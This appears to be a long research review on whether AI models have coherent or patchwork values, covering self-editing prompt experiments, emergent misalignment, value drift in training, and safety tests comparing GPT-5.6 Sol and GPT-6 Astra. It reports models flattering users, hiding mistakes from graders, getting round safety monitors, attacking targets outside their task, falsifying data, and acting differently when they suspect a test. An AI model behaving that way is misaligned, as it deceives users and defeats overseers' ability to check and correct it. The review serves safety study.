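| | The same wrong reply every time | Different wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork of values | Kindness always outweighs caution, so the assistant praises the poems | Kindness and caution are about equally strong, so it praises the poems on one attempt and avoids the question on another |
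| Single goal of keeping him as a user | It always praises the poems | It flatters him on one attempt and on another alarms him so that he will keep asking for advice |

Both assistants in the middle column score 0, and both in the last column score well above 0. A stable patchwork therefore scores as consistent, while a single goal pursued clumsily scores as a hot mess. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the team's single score combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

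RobertM mainly objected that the paper presented its technical measure as if it were incoherence in the ordinary sense. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all its error would count as incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. He also pointed out that a system hiding a harmful goal would behave well during testing. Its only mistakes would be ordinary slips that vary from one attempt to the next, so it would look incoherent and friendly.

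*The Hot Mess of AI* was revised after a member of its team accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The earlier abstract described models as becoming "more incoherent" when they reason for longer. The current one applies this only to their failures and replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Both versions predict that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

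One commenter defended part of that prediction. Many people who worry about misaligned AI expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal. It would usually identify the action that best served that goal, so it should fail in the same way each time. For example, one agent learned to run to the right in a video game when its developers wanted it to collect a coin, and it went right consistently. Scattered failures would therefore count against this view.

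This argument is reasonable for a system that openly acts on a wrong goal in a task where the goal makes a difference. Few goals would lead a model to choose a wrong answer in chemistry, so GPQA and MMLU are weak evidence here. SWE-bench and the safety questions are more relevant. A model that wanted to finish repairs as quickly as possible, for example, would tend to skip the same steps and fail the same tests. The variable failures on long tasks are therefore modest evidence that the models of mid-2025 weren't competently and openly pursuing one wrong goal. They aren't evidence that these models had many goals, or that more capable systems will have many.

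The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency to last. A language model produces a sequence of states, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sequences amount to optimising one fixed objective. RobertM replied, in a passage he had Claude write, that only a vanishingly small fraction produce grammatical English either, but models write it fluently because training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random. What developers train for therefore matters more than how rare goal-directed systems are, and developers increasingly train for long projects, in which inconsistent work earns a lower score.

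The team itself expects more capable models to make consistent mistakes when the training objective is badly specified. It divides bias into the gap between what a model does and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. It worries that greater capability will shrink both the variance and the first gap, so that most of the remaining error comes from the second. It believes the second gap was negligible in its own tasks, where the right answers were clear.

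If users rate praise more highly than honest warnings, for example, a more capable assistant would flatter the poet more reliably. It could do so without having a single goal. Ratings of conversations reward flattery only in conversation, so the same assistant could still aim for correctness when it repairs code.

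## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In the experiments so far, researchers questioned language models or counted their mistakes, and the models could not change themselves. Researchers can study reflection by letting a model edit text that it will read later. The obvious choice is the system prompt, a block of instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins and follows throughout.

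Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models control of their own system prompts: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok-4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Every run started from an empty prompt. In each round, the model read the current prompt, drafted a new one, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then adopted the draft, abandoned it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile. Runs lasted up to 20 rounds, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101.

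He used three sets of instructions. The first gave the model no goal and told it it could do nothing if it preferred, the second asked it to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. He ran each model three times with each set, for 54 runs in all. None of the instructions asked a model to look for conflicts among its values, so the experiment tests what models do when they are free to reflect, not whether they can reconcile their values when asked.

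### When the models stopped

Whether a model stopped of its own accord depended mostly on which model it was:

| Model | Runs it chose to end (of 9) | Average last round | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

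The instructions mattered less. Models ended 15 of the 18 runs with no goal, 9 of the 18 with a happiness goal and 7 of the 18 with an improvement goal. General capability probably doesn't explain the gap between models, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out at about the same time as the two Claude models. With only three runs per condition, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is hard to attribute to chance.

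Stroganov uses "convergence" to mean that a model stops rewriting its prompt, which does not imply that its values have consolidated. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after writing a 147-word prompt that listed six principles, including honesty about uncertainty, respect for people's autonomy, and curiosity, without ranking them. The model had examined these separate values and accepted them as they were.

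Gemini 3 Pro's rewrites were closer to the circular trades of a money pump. In one happiness run, it gave each new version of itself a name and a philosophy. Round 10 produced the Weaver, who found joy in tying threads together. In round 11 the model replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and does not grow. In round 12 it replaced the Gardener, whose work felt like a burden, with the Resonance. Rounds 14 to 16 repeated the Weaver, the Gardener and the Resonance in the same order.

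Each replacement looks like a preference, and together the preferences form a cycle. But Gemini never compared all the versions side by side, and asking for a happier version encourages the model to find fault with the current one, even though the instructions allowed it to stop. Cycling also caused the model no loss that it could learn from.

### Which values the prompts contained

Stroganov used a language model to split the first and last prompts of every run into statements and sort the values they expressed. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were the most widespread, each appearing in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt the model adopted. Helpfulness fell just short because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the prompts of GPT-5.1 and the Claude models and rare in the others.

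A shared list doesn't mean that reflection made the models converge. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The models seem mostly to have written down what they would have said anyway. He searched the prompts from the runs without a goal for words about deception, domination and power-seeking, and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but a model hiding a goal would be unlikely to write it in a prompt that researchers could read.

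If reflection merged values, the prompts should have ended up with fewer, broader ones. This happened, if at all, only in the Claude runs. In the improvement runs, Grok-4 kept adding values, and one of its prompts grew from 78 words to 212. In one round its only change was to add "health literacy", which it called "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew to between about 900 and 2,800 words as it gave itself permission to feel glad, relax and stop. Of the 54 runs, 22 dropped at least one of four groups of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier prompt had included, but GPT-4o and Gemini often dropped a value in one round and added another in the next.

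The best candidate for consolidation is a happiness run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The original prompt had separate headings for honesty, curiosity, engagement and uncertainty, with instructions for applying them. Sonnet removed the instructions because it concluded that values produce the right behaviour without them. Perhaps it came to see admitting uncertainty as a special case of truth, which would be a small example of value systematization.

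A simpler explanation is that training had already made Sonnet an honest and helpful assistant, and a short system prompt leaves more to the weights. Sonnet found that the eight-word prompt worked as well as a 50-word one in more than 15 test conversations, but it might have got the same result with no prompt. If Sonnet's trained values vary by context, the short prompt hides this without changing them.

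### A hundred rounds without a detectable change

GPT-4o's longest run shows the risk of inferring a model's values from the prompt it writes. Over 101 rounds, GPT-4o kept its vocabulary of shared values and claimed steady progress. In round 50, it claimed to have evolved remarkably in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and replaced words in them, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". In its improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new each round, although the prompts stayed about the same length.

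To test whether the edits had any effect, Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, spread from the first to the 96th. For each, he generated two new answers to a question from the model's own tests, one under the old prompt and one under the new. GPT-4o then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict counted only if the same answer won both times, which happened in none of the 20 pairs.

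This doesn't quite show that the answers were the same. If GPT-4o had guessed at random, the same answer would have won both times in about half the pairs, so 20 failures in a row would happen about once in a million tries. It must have chosen by position, as it did when Mazeika and colleagues offered it a car or 3,000 dollars and it answered "A" in both orders. The differences between the answers were too small to overcome this habit, but another judge might have detected them. Each test also compared a prompt only with the one just before it, so small changes could have added up over a hundred rounds without the audit detecting them.

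Other models' rewrites did affect their answers, though not always for the better:

| Model | Pairs compared | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model again judged its own behaviour, so the table records whether a model preferred its revised behaviour, not whether the behaviour improved. GPT-5.1 made itself worse even by its own judgement, mostly by writing long prompts that led to wordy answers. The models also tested their revisions poorly. In 631 notes from the improvement runs, no model considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to check. An agent that revises its values after one conversation may be responding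 to ordinary variation in its own replies.

### Coding agents that edited their values

Competition on a task might push self-revision in a particular direction. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values in a file that it read at the start of every session. The agent then spent 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes improving a program. The statements were based on the four broad types of value in Schwartz's theory: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence (concern for others). The openness statement included an instruction to prefer a bold transformation to a safe, incremental tweak. One control group received a sentence saying that the agent had no values, and the other received an irrelevant text of similar length.

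The fixed statements influenced what the agents built. One task was a contest problem in which a program has two seconds to draw the best polygon it can. The usual method adjusts the shape column by column. All ten openness agents replaced it with a more flexible search, while all ten conservation agents kept to columns. Every openness agent ended with a higher score than every conservation agent.

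Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task with agents that could edit their values in every session. The table gives the average final score on test cases that the agents never saw:

| Initial statement | Statement fixed | Agent may edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
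| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Highest minus lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The spread shrank about threefold because openness fell and conservation rose. The other four changed too little to distinguish from chance. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers repeat an experiment and remeasure its most extreme groups, but the original gap between openness and conservation was too clear for this to explain much of the decrease.

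However, the spread is in the scores, and agents with different values can reach similar scores, especially if they all learn the same useful tricks. Suppose an openness agent and a conservation agent both add "leave a tenth of a second before the time limit" to their statements. Both programs would improve, and their scores might move closer together, even though one agent still preferred bold changes and the other cautious ones.

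Scores are also a poor measure of how far apart two sets of values are. The researchers rewrote the conservation statement as rules, as target outcomes, and as character traits, without changing its commitments. Average scores ranged from 478,644 for the rules to 524,396 for the outcomes, a gap of 45,752 points. That is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the six groups that edited their values. With only ten runs per version, chance could explain much of the difference, and none of the rewrites differed significantly from the original. This uncertainty is another reason not to infer similar values from similar scores.

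In a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had become highly specific to the task and had grown to several times their original length. General values had turned into long, narrow advice, which is the reverse of the consolidation that *Value systematization* describes. One would expect this from agents that edit a file to score well on one problem. Nobody tested whether the advice helped on another task, where an agent with broader values might have had the advantage.

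### Deliberating before giving advice

Reflection might unify the values that a model writes down and still have little effect on what it does. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning brings a model's replies closer to its stated values. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice, and asked the model whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. The model then replied to the person, directly in one condition and after four written steps of reasoning in another. Another language model identified the values in each reply.

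The researchers scored the match between stated values and replies on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would get about 0.3. On 500 of the situations, the scores were:

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match between replies and stated values in three of the four models. The differences are statistically reliable but small. A second measure adds up the distance between a model's stated values and its reply across ten values, for a maximum of 20 steps. If the model wanted to encourage a value, a neutral reply is one step away and a reply that discouraged it is two. Over the full set of situations, GPT-4o's direct replies were about 3.4 steps from its stated values and its reasoned replies about 3.6.

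A model asked in advance about the poet who plans to leave his job might say it wants to encourage both his independence and his security. When it replies directly, it mentions both, but after reasoning it may decide that his savings are the urgent matter and write only about those, which puts the reply one step further from its stated values. That could be a failure to act on a value, as Rakshit and colleagues argue, or a sensible decision about what the poet most needs to hear. Their measure does not distinguish between the two, and would also penalise a model that had settled a conflict by giving one value priority.

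GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as achievement, power and stimulation that its replies left out, while security and concern for everyone's welfare usually appeared in both. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training the model to give socially acceptable replies filters out the more self-interested considerations. If so, a value learned in one stage of training overrode the weighing of values in the model's reasoning, which looks more like a patchwork of values than a single goal governing both reasoning and replies.

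The researchers also built a system that compares a model's output with its stated values and rewrites it. Two rounds of rewriting GPT-4o's replies raised the match score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of rewriting only its reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. Part of the first gain comes from using the same tool to guide and score the rewriting, but human judges who didn't know which reply was which also found that the rewritten replies fitted the stated values better. To follow a principle, an agent may therefore need to check its actions against it afterwards, since thinking about the principle beforehand did little.

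Other work gives the same reason for caution about stated values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) reports that the value preferences five small models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those in their long answers. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, rankings from 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other only sometimes predicted models' behaviour in new situations.

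### How one might measure reflection

Researchers have barely begun to test for value systematization directly. Tim Hua proposed it as a research topic in *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*. He worries that a system could begin with good values, reflect on them, and end up with simpler ones that are bad. He doesn't think this is a real problem in current models, but expects them to give enough signal for researchers to develop measurements before they are needed. He planned a project through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, but the project does not appear to have published results yet.

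Researchers could run a direct test with the bakery assistant. They would train or instruct a model to follow the assistant's three rules against stealing, cheating and lying, record its verdicts on a large set of cases, let it revise the rules, and record its verdicts again. The useful cases are those where the old rules never conflicted, such as the harmless lie to the apprentice, because only merging the rules should change these verdicts. A control group of models should rewrite the rules for style alone, because any rewording may shift some answers.

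The test would have to distinguish a real change from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for traits such as accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests. In two small open models, most of the noise came from the model's own variability, not from mistakes by the AI judge, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better judge would. Suppose the bakery assistant refuses to tell a harmless lie in 18 of 20 cases before it revises its rules and in 14 of 20 afterwards. An unchanged assistant that refuses 80% of the time would show a difference at least that large in about one in six comparisons. If the counts were 90 of 100 before and 70 of 100 afterwards, chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

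Such a test would be more informative if it compared several models of different ability from the same developer, to show whether more capable models merge their values more. Stroganov's comparison can't settle this because his models differed in many ways besides ability.

### Weights, memory and stakes

All the self-editing experiments changed only text, not the models' weights. Training a model on its own writing could make a revision permanent, and *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that developers increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. One commenter on Hua's proposal thinks human values form in a similar way. Someone who feels bad when people and some animals suffer might summarise this as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad", repeat it often, and eventually feel bad about shrimp too. A developer could test whether this happens in a model by training it on its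 own summaries and then testing it on cases that the summaries cover but its original values did not. Such training may also have side effects, since *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) points out that values are related and that training a model in one can alter its behaviour on another.

Most of the agents also had very little memory. Stroganov's models left a note for the next round, and Liang and colleagues' agents kept only their code, their notes and, in the editing runs, their values. With a longer memory, a revision might outlast the text that introduced it. In a small pilot for *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited a model's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. On one measure of wording, the replies of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still differed from the originals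 about 98% as much as they had under the edited description. The memories may have carried the change forward, but almost any change to a model's input alters its wording, and the researchers say the pilot can't separate the two effects.

In a larger study, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), language models played about 1,200 characters with values taken from an international survey. After each conversation, the character's memory recorded its reflections on its values and whether it meant to change them. Only 2% to 7% of the characters drifted substantially over repeated conversations. But more than half had never expressed their assigned values, and assigned values may be easier or harder to shift than a model's own.

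Finally, Stroganov's models faced no penalty for inconsistent values. They talked to copies of themselves, a prompt that recommended both bluntness and tact never lost them money or a customer, and the instructions said openly that this was an experiment. This setup lacked the pressure that the money-pump argument relies on. It also gave the models one less reason to resist changes to their values. Some models have reasoned about how to keep their present values when they believed that training would change them, but a model that edits a prompt can experiment freely, because it can restore the old version in the next round.

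## What one model's values predict about its successor

A model that rewrites its own prompt keeps its weights, so most of what shapes its behaviour stays the same. A developer who replaces the model may change nearly all of it. How much the old model's behaviour tells us about the new one depends partly on what the two have in common, which differs between the three kinds of successor:

| Successor | Weights | Data | Training recipe | Written principles |
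|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with more resources | Identical | Identical | Identical | Identical in training, though the system prompt may change |
| The same model trained further | The old weights, adjusted | The old data, plus new data for the latest rounds | New for the latest rounds | The old ones, unless the developer revises them between rounds |
| A new model trained from scratch | None of the old ones | Probably much of the old data, sometimes with text by the old model | Probably a revised version of the old one | Probably a revised version of the old ones |

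The training recipe is the order of the training stages and the rules for scoring replies. Written principles are a company's documents on how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, the company teaches the Model Spec by having a model work through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations. Two models taught the same document can therefore learn different values if the examples or the scoring differ.

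Even identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and found them in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to mention anything, so Astra may have suspected a test equally often at both settings. But if its suspicion did differ, and suspicion affects how it behaves, its values could look different at the two settings even though its weights were the same.

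### One test record, three possible successors

Suppose developers test an assistant in 100 situations. It tells the user the truth in 95 of them and says what will please the user in the other five, where the user has shared something they made, such as a poem or a plan for a café. During training, human graders approved of the truth in situations like the 95, where they could look up the answer, and of praise in situations like the five, where it seemed kind.

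Random slips could also produce five failures, which the developers can check by running the tests again. There are about 75 million ways to choose five situations out of 100, so if an honest assistant slipped at random five times in each run, the second run would repeat the same five about once in 75 million tries. If the same five come up again, something about those situations is almost certainly producing the pleasing replies.

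Two accounts then remain. The assistant may have a patchwork of values, with honesty guiding it in most situations and a wish to please guiding it when people share their own work. Or it may say whatever graders approve of, a single rule that explains all 100 results. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict every result. A developer who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so after 100 results, or after 10,000.

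Now compare three more capable successors. The first row of the table shows one that keeps the patchwork, the second one that has consolidated on honesty, and the third one that has consolidated on saying what graders approve:

| | The old 100 tests | A user shows it his first novel | It finds a mistake in its own report that no grader would notice | Graders begin to prefer frank criticism of poems |
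|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | 95 honest replies, 5 pleasing ones | Praises the novel | Reports the mistake | Still praises poems |
| Honesty | 100 honest replies | Gives a frank opinion | Reports the mistake | Criticises poems frankly, as before |
| Approval | 95 honest replies, 5 pleasing ones | Praises the novel | Hides the mistake | Starts to criticise poems |

On the old tests, the approval-seeking successor behaves exactly like its predecessor, while the honest successor differs in five cases. A developer who treated close resemblance as a sign of safety would therefore prefer the approval-seeking successor, even though it hides its mistakes.

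The difference matters more as a system takes on harder work. Suppose the old assistant mostly answered questions whose answers graders could look up, while the successor writes market analyses that would take a person a week. If graders would miss a mistake in 30 of every 100 analyses, the successor that seeks approval would hide those 30 mistakes and still match its predecessor on the old tests.

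Fixing the five failures can make the three kinds of system harder to tell apart. Suppose the developers notice the flattery, instruct the graders to approve frank criticism, and train the assistant further. A patchwork system stops trying to please in those situations, an honest system is honest anyway, and an approval-seeking system adapts to the graders' new instructions. All three now give 100 honest replies, so the old tests can no longer identify even the honest successor.

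The record also doesn't show whether the old assistant would settle on approval or honesty if it examined its own values. If it looked for one rule behind its past behaviour, approval would fit all 100 replies and honesty only 95. If it judged each rule by its present values, as Ngo's idea of conservatism implies, and it cared about honesty, it would reject approval and treat the five pleasing replies as mistakes.

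The kind of successor also matters here. Further training could write the approval rule into the weights, which longer reasoning alone would not do. A new model trained partly on the old one's replies would pick up both the 95 and the five, but not whatever had caused either.

### Bad code and bad advice

A developer who retrains a model to fix one value needs to know whether its other values will change. The best-known evidence that they may is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, and according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed misaligned preferences far outside programming.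 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open Qwen model built for programming.

Two kinds of control training did not have this effect. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code presented as teaching material. The second control is more informative because its code was also flawed. An assistant that puts flaws in a customer's program unasked is probably malicious, whereas one that writes flawed code for a class is doing what it was asked to do. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such answers, and then behaved like that assistant on other tasks.

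Later researchers fine-tuned models on different kinds of narrow bad behaviour and found that the models converged on a shared representation of general misalignment. The representation was linear. Roughly, it corresponded to one direction in the network's activations, like the vector that drew the maze network towards the corner. The researchers argue that the broad change is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better. If they are right, a network learns to behave badly in general more easily than it learns to behave badly only when writing code. In the example of the 100 tests, rewarding five flattering replies could then make the model flatter people about much more than poems and café plans.

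This is the best experimental evidence here for one character behind many behaviours, but it does not show a single goal. One direction in the activations could turn on many separate habits, and the model trained on flawed code in Graham and colleagues' study had no consistent account of who it was. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. That training covered many situations, so losing it would make the model seem to change character in all of them. But this account also has to explain why training on the teaching examples did no such damage.

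### Values that move together

Emergent misalignment involves bad behaviour, but Arora and colleagues looked for similar side effects with 15 values, most of them desirable. They took four public collections of paired replies, had a language model list the values each reply expressed, and kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed a given value. For each value separately, they trained eight open models to prefer the reply that expressed it, then had the models write about 212 political topics.

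Steering a model towards one value also strengthened related ones. Models steered towards creativity expressed more innovation, those steered towards empathy expressed more understanding, and those steered towards justice expressed more fairness. Less obviously, models trained for privacy refused more harmful requests, while models trained for creativity refused fewer, even fewer than models trained for deception or violence. Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more validating.

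Some of these links may come from how the replies were labeled. A reply that shows empathy usually shows understanding as well, so a language model listing the values in a reply will often list both. The links also come mainly from models that had a system prompt asking for the value in addition to the training. Training alone raised the share of replies expressing the target value only from just under 3% to about 4% in finished assistants, but from under 2% to between 5% and 11% in base models. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to make its values harder to shift, so a successor made with a little further training should be easier to predict.

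Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured the links more directly. They had four language models rate actions in short scenes where someone acts for or against one of Schwartz's ten basic values. They then steered each model towards security, or away from power, pleasure or excitement, mostly by putting a few examples in the prompt, and had it rate the actions again. For every pair of values, they calculated whether the changes in ratings were correlated across scenes. The correlation is positive if, for example, steering towards security raises a model's support for conformity in the same scenes where it raises its support for security.

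The correlations were weak. Chen and Shen combine them into one score for the whole set of values, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 when they steered the models by prompt. Depending on the scaling, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation between 0.04 and 0.13, where 1 would mean that two values always moved together. The correlations were concentrated in some values, often conformity, tradition and security, and steering towards security involved a different group of values from steering away from pleasure. Steering could also move the targeted value in the wrong direction, as it did every time the researchers tried to make GPT-4o mini value excitement less.

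These results fit linked patches of values better than a single character. If one character produced all ten values, steering any of them should shift roughly the same set, and the links should be strong. Chen and Shen also found that neighbouring values in Schwartz's theory of human values tended to have similarly strong links. A model could have learned this arrangement from human writing, where people who care about tradition often care about conformity too. The links would then reflect which values usually go together in people, and no single value would need to explain the rest.

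Emergent misalignment and the weaker links can both be real, because a network may store some broad features that many situations share, such as whether the assistant means well, along with many local tendencies. A small change to a broad feature would then affect behaviour widely, while a change to a local tendency would affect only closely related behaviour. Nobody can yet predict, before retraining a model, which of these a given set of examples will change.

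### Which stage of training sets the values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced when a model acquires its positions on contested topics. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At regular points during further training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate whether each reply supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

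Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it acted quickly. The researchers compared two common datasets, WildChat (real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the effect appearing within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral reply by one point and of a supportive reply by 15. The models were picking up the stances in the examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

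Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, Llama and Qwen models that shared none of GPT-3.5's weights picked up its habit from text that people had collected for a different purpose. This would mean a new model can inherit a stance such as neutrality on immigration without anyone writing it into a set of principles.

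Next the researchers applied preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two replies. Training on two widely used collections of reply pairs changed the models' positions little overall, although on climate change two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. The researchers give a plausible reason for the small changes. The preferred and rejected replies usually differ in tone or length but take the same side, so the training rarely rewards one position over another.

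To test this explanation, they made 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Preference training could now move a model's positions, but how far depended on the method. One method, which increases the probability of the preferred reply relative to the starting model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way. When the pairs favoured opposition instead, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, which penalises a model for departing from its starting point, left support within two points of where it had been.

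A successor trained further in this way therefore inherits its predecessor's positions partly by design, unless the developer chooses examples that contradict them. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others that found the same pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. The evidence covers the opinions small models express in single replies, but not reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model could acquire habits that aren't opinions, such as hiding a mistake.

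### Two consecutive models from OpenAI

The experiments above changed one thing at a time. Companies usually change many things between releases, and the clearest recent example is the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes that run from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. This suggests a newly trained model, which would share none of Sol's weights. OpenAI gave both models the same tests:

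| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a safety monitor that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended, harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
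| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI wrote the tests with warnings and with the safety monitor after Astra had finished training, so it can't have trained Astra to pass them. It didn't train Astra on planted targets either, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised action in other tasks. Restraint that Astra learned in some situations seems to have carried over to new ones.

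Written rules about when to ask cut Sol's harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra did better without the rules than Sol did with them. Training may have given Astra a habit of asking that Sol needed a prompt to show, which would be a difference in values, or Astra may be better at judging what a user would object to.

The coding comparison controls conditions most closely. OpenAI took real tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had each model write the next turn. If the two models were equally likely to receive a serious flag, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer sees.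 Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although the gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

Astra looked far more restrained than its predecessor, Sol, on OpenAI's test with planted targets, but an outside test gave the opposite result. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra took unsanctioned action against outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Both tests gave the models very hard security problems and left them free to attack something outside the task.

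### Different values, more ability or a different test

Greater ability could explain the rise in AISI's test. For example, if both models attempted such an action in 40% of runs, and Sol completed 16% of its attempts and Astra 73%, the rates of completed actions would be 6.4% and 29.2%. These are close to the reported figures, even though both models would attempt the action equally often.

Ability doesn't explain the fall from 55.4% to zero on the planted target. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs, so it almost always had a reason to look for a shortcut. The planted target was also no harder to break into than some of the easier problems in the same collection. Either Astra's values differ from Sol's in this situation, or something about the test made it behave differently.

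Astra's behaviour depended on the test conditions. In an earlier round of AISI's tests, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra took unsanctioned action in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left it unclear whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often addressed whether an action was within scope before Astra took it anyway, and often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. AISI warns that if Astra acts this way only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results would be notably weaker evidence about its behaviour in real settings. It adds that models from other companies had acted outside their scope after mistaking real systems for simulated ones.

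Apollo's tests of Astra were also inconclusive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra never did so in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause. Apollo concluded that these low rates aren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because it had little time for testing and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

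A patchwork of context-bound values would explain much of this. Astra may have a value of restraint that is strongly active when there are warnings, refusals or explicit limits, and weakly active when there are none. The planted target doesn't quite fit, since no instruction mentioned it, but OpenAI's penalties for cheating in other tasks may have discouraged similar behaviour. A single goal, to finish the task without doing anything that graders had penalised, would predict much the same results. The approval successor from the illustration has this goal, and no published comparison distinguishes it from the patchwork.

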